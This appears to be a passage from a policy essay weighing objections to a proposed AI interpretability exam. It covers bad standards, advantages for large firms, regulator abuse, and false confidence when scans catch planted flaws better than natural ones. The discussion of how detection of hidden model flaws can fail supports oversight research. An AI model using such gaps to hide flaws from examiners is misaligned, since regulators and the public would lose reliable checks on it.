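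But the incentive helps only if the standard is a good one, and regulators could choose the wrong method. A law written in 2024 might well have required sparse autoencoders, which later did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. Regulators can avoid this by setting a target for results instead of requiring a particular method. Companies could then pass by testing behaviour alone, but prizes and grants can support research into how models work internally.

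Another objection is that large companies would benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's plan would exempt smaller firms, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether exemptions based on revenue spare them the burden. With an interpretability exam, a company with the best tools could also keep them secret while its rivals failed. The law could require companies that pass to license their tools at a reasonable price.

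Le Pogam also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. AI Futures Project has a related worry that, under its own risk limit, a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. A government would find it harder, though not impossible, to abuse an exam with a fixed pass mark and hidden answers.

The most serious objection is that a weak exam could create false confidence. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden flaw. If a scan catches 90% of such flaws and finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls to about 1%. But if the scan catches 90% of flaws planted to test it and only half of those that arise naturally, the real chance is about 5%, nearly five times what an official who trusted the exam would believe. AI Futures Project warns that poorly run risk assessments could also crowd out rules that are harder to game.

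Legislators could limit this danger by requiring developers to report every serious flaw they find after release. The examiner could then count how many the scan had missed and lower its estimate of the detection rate. Developers would also need a reason to stay careful after passing. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules, so a pass wouldn't protect a careless one in court.
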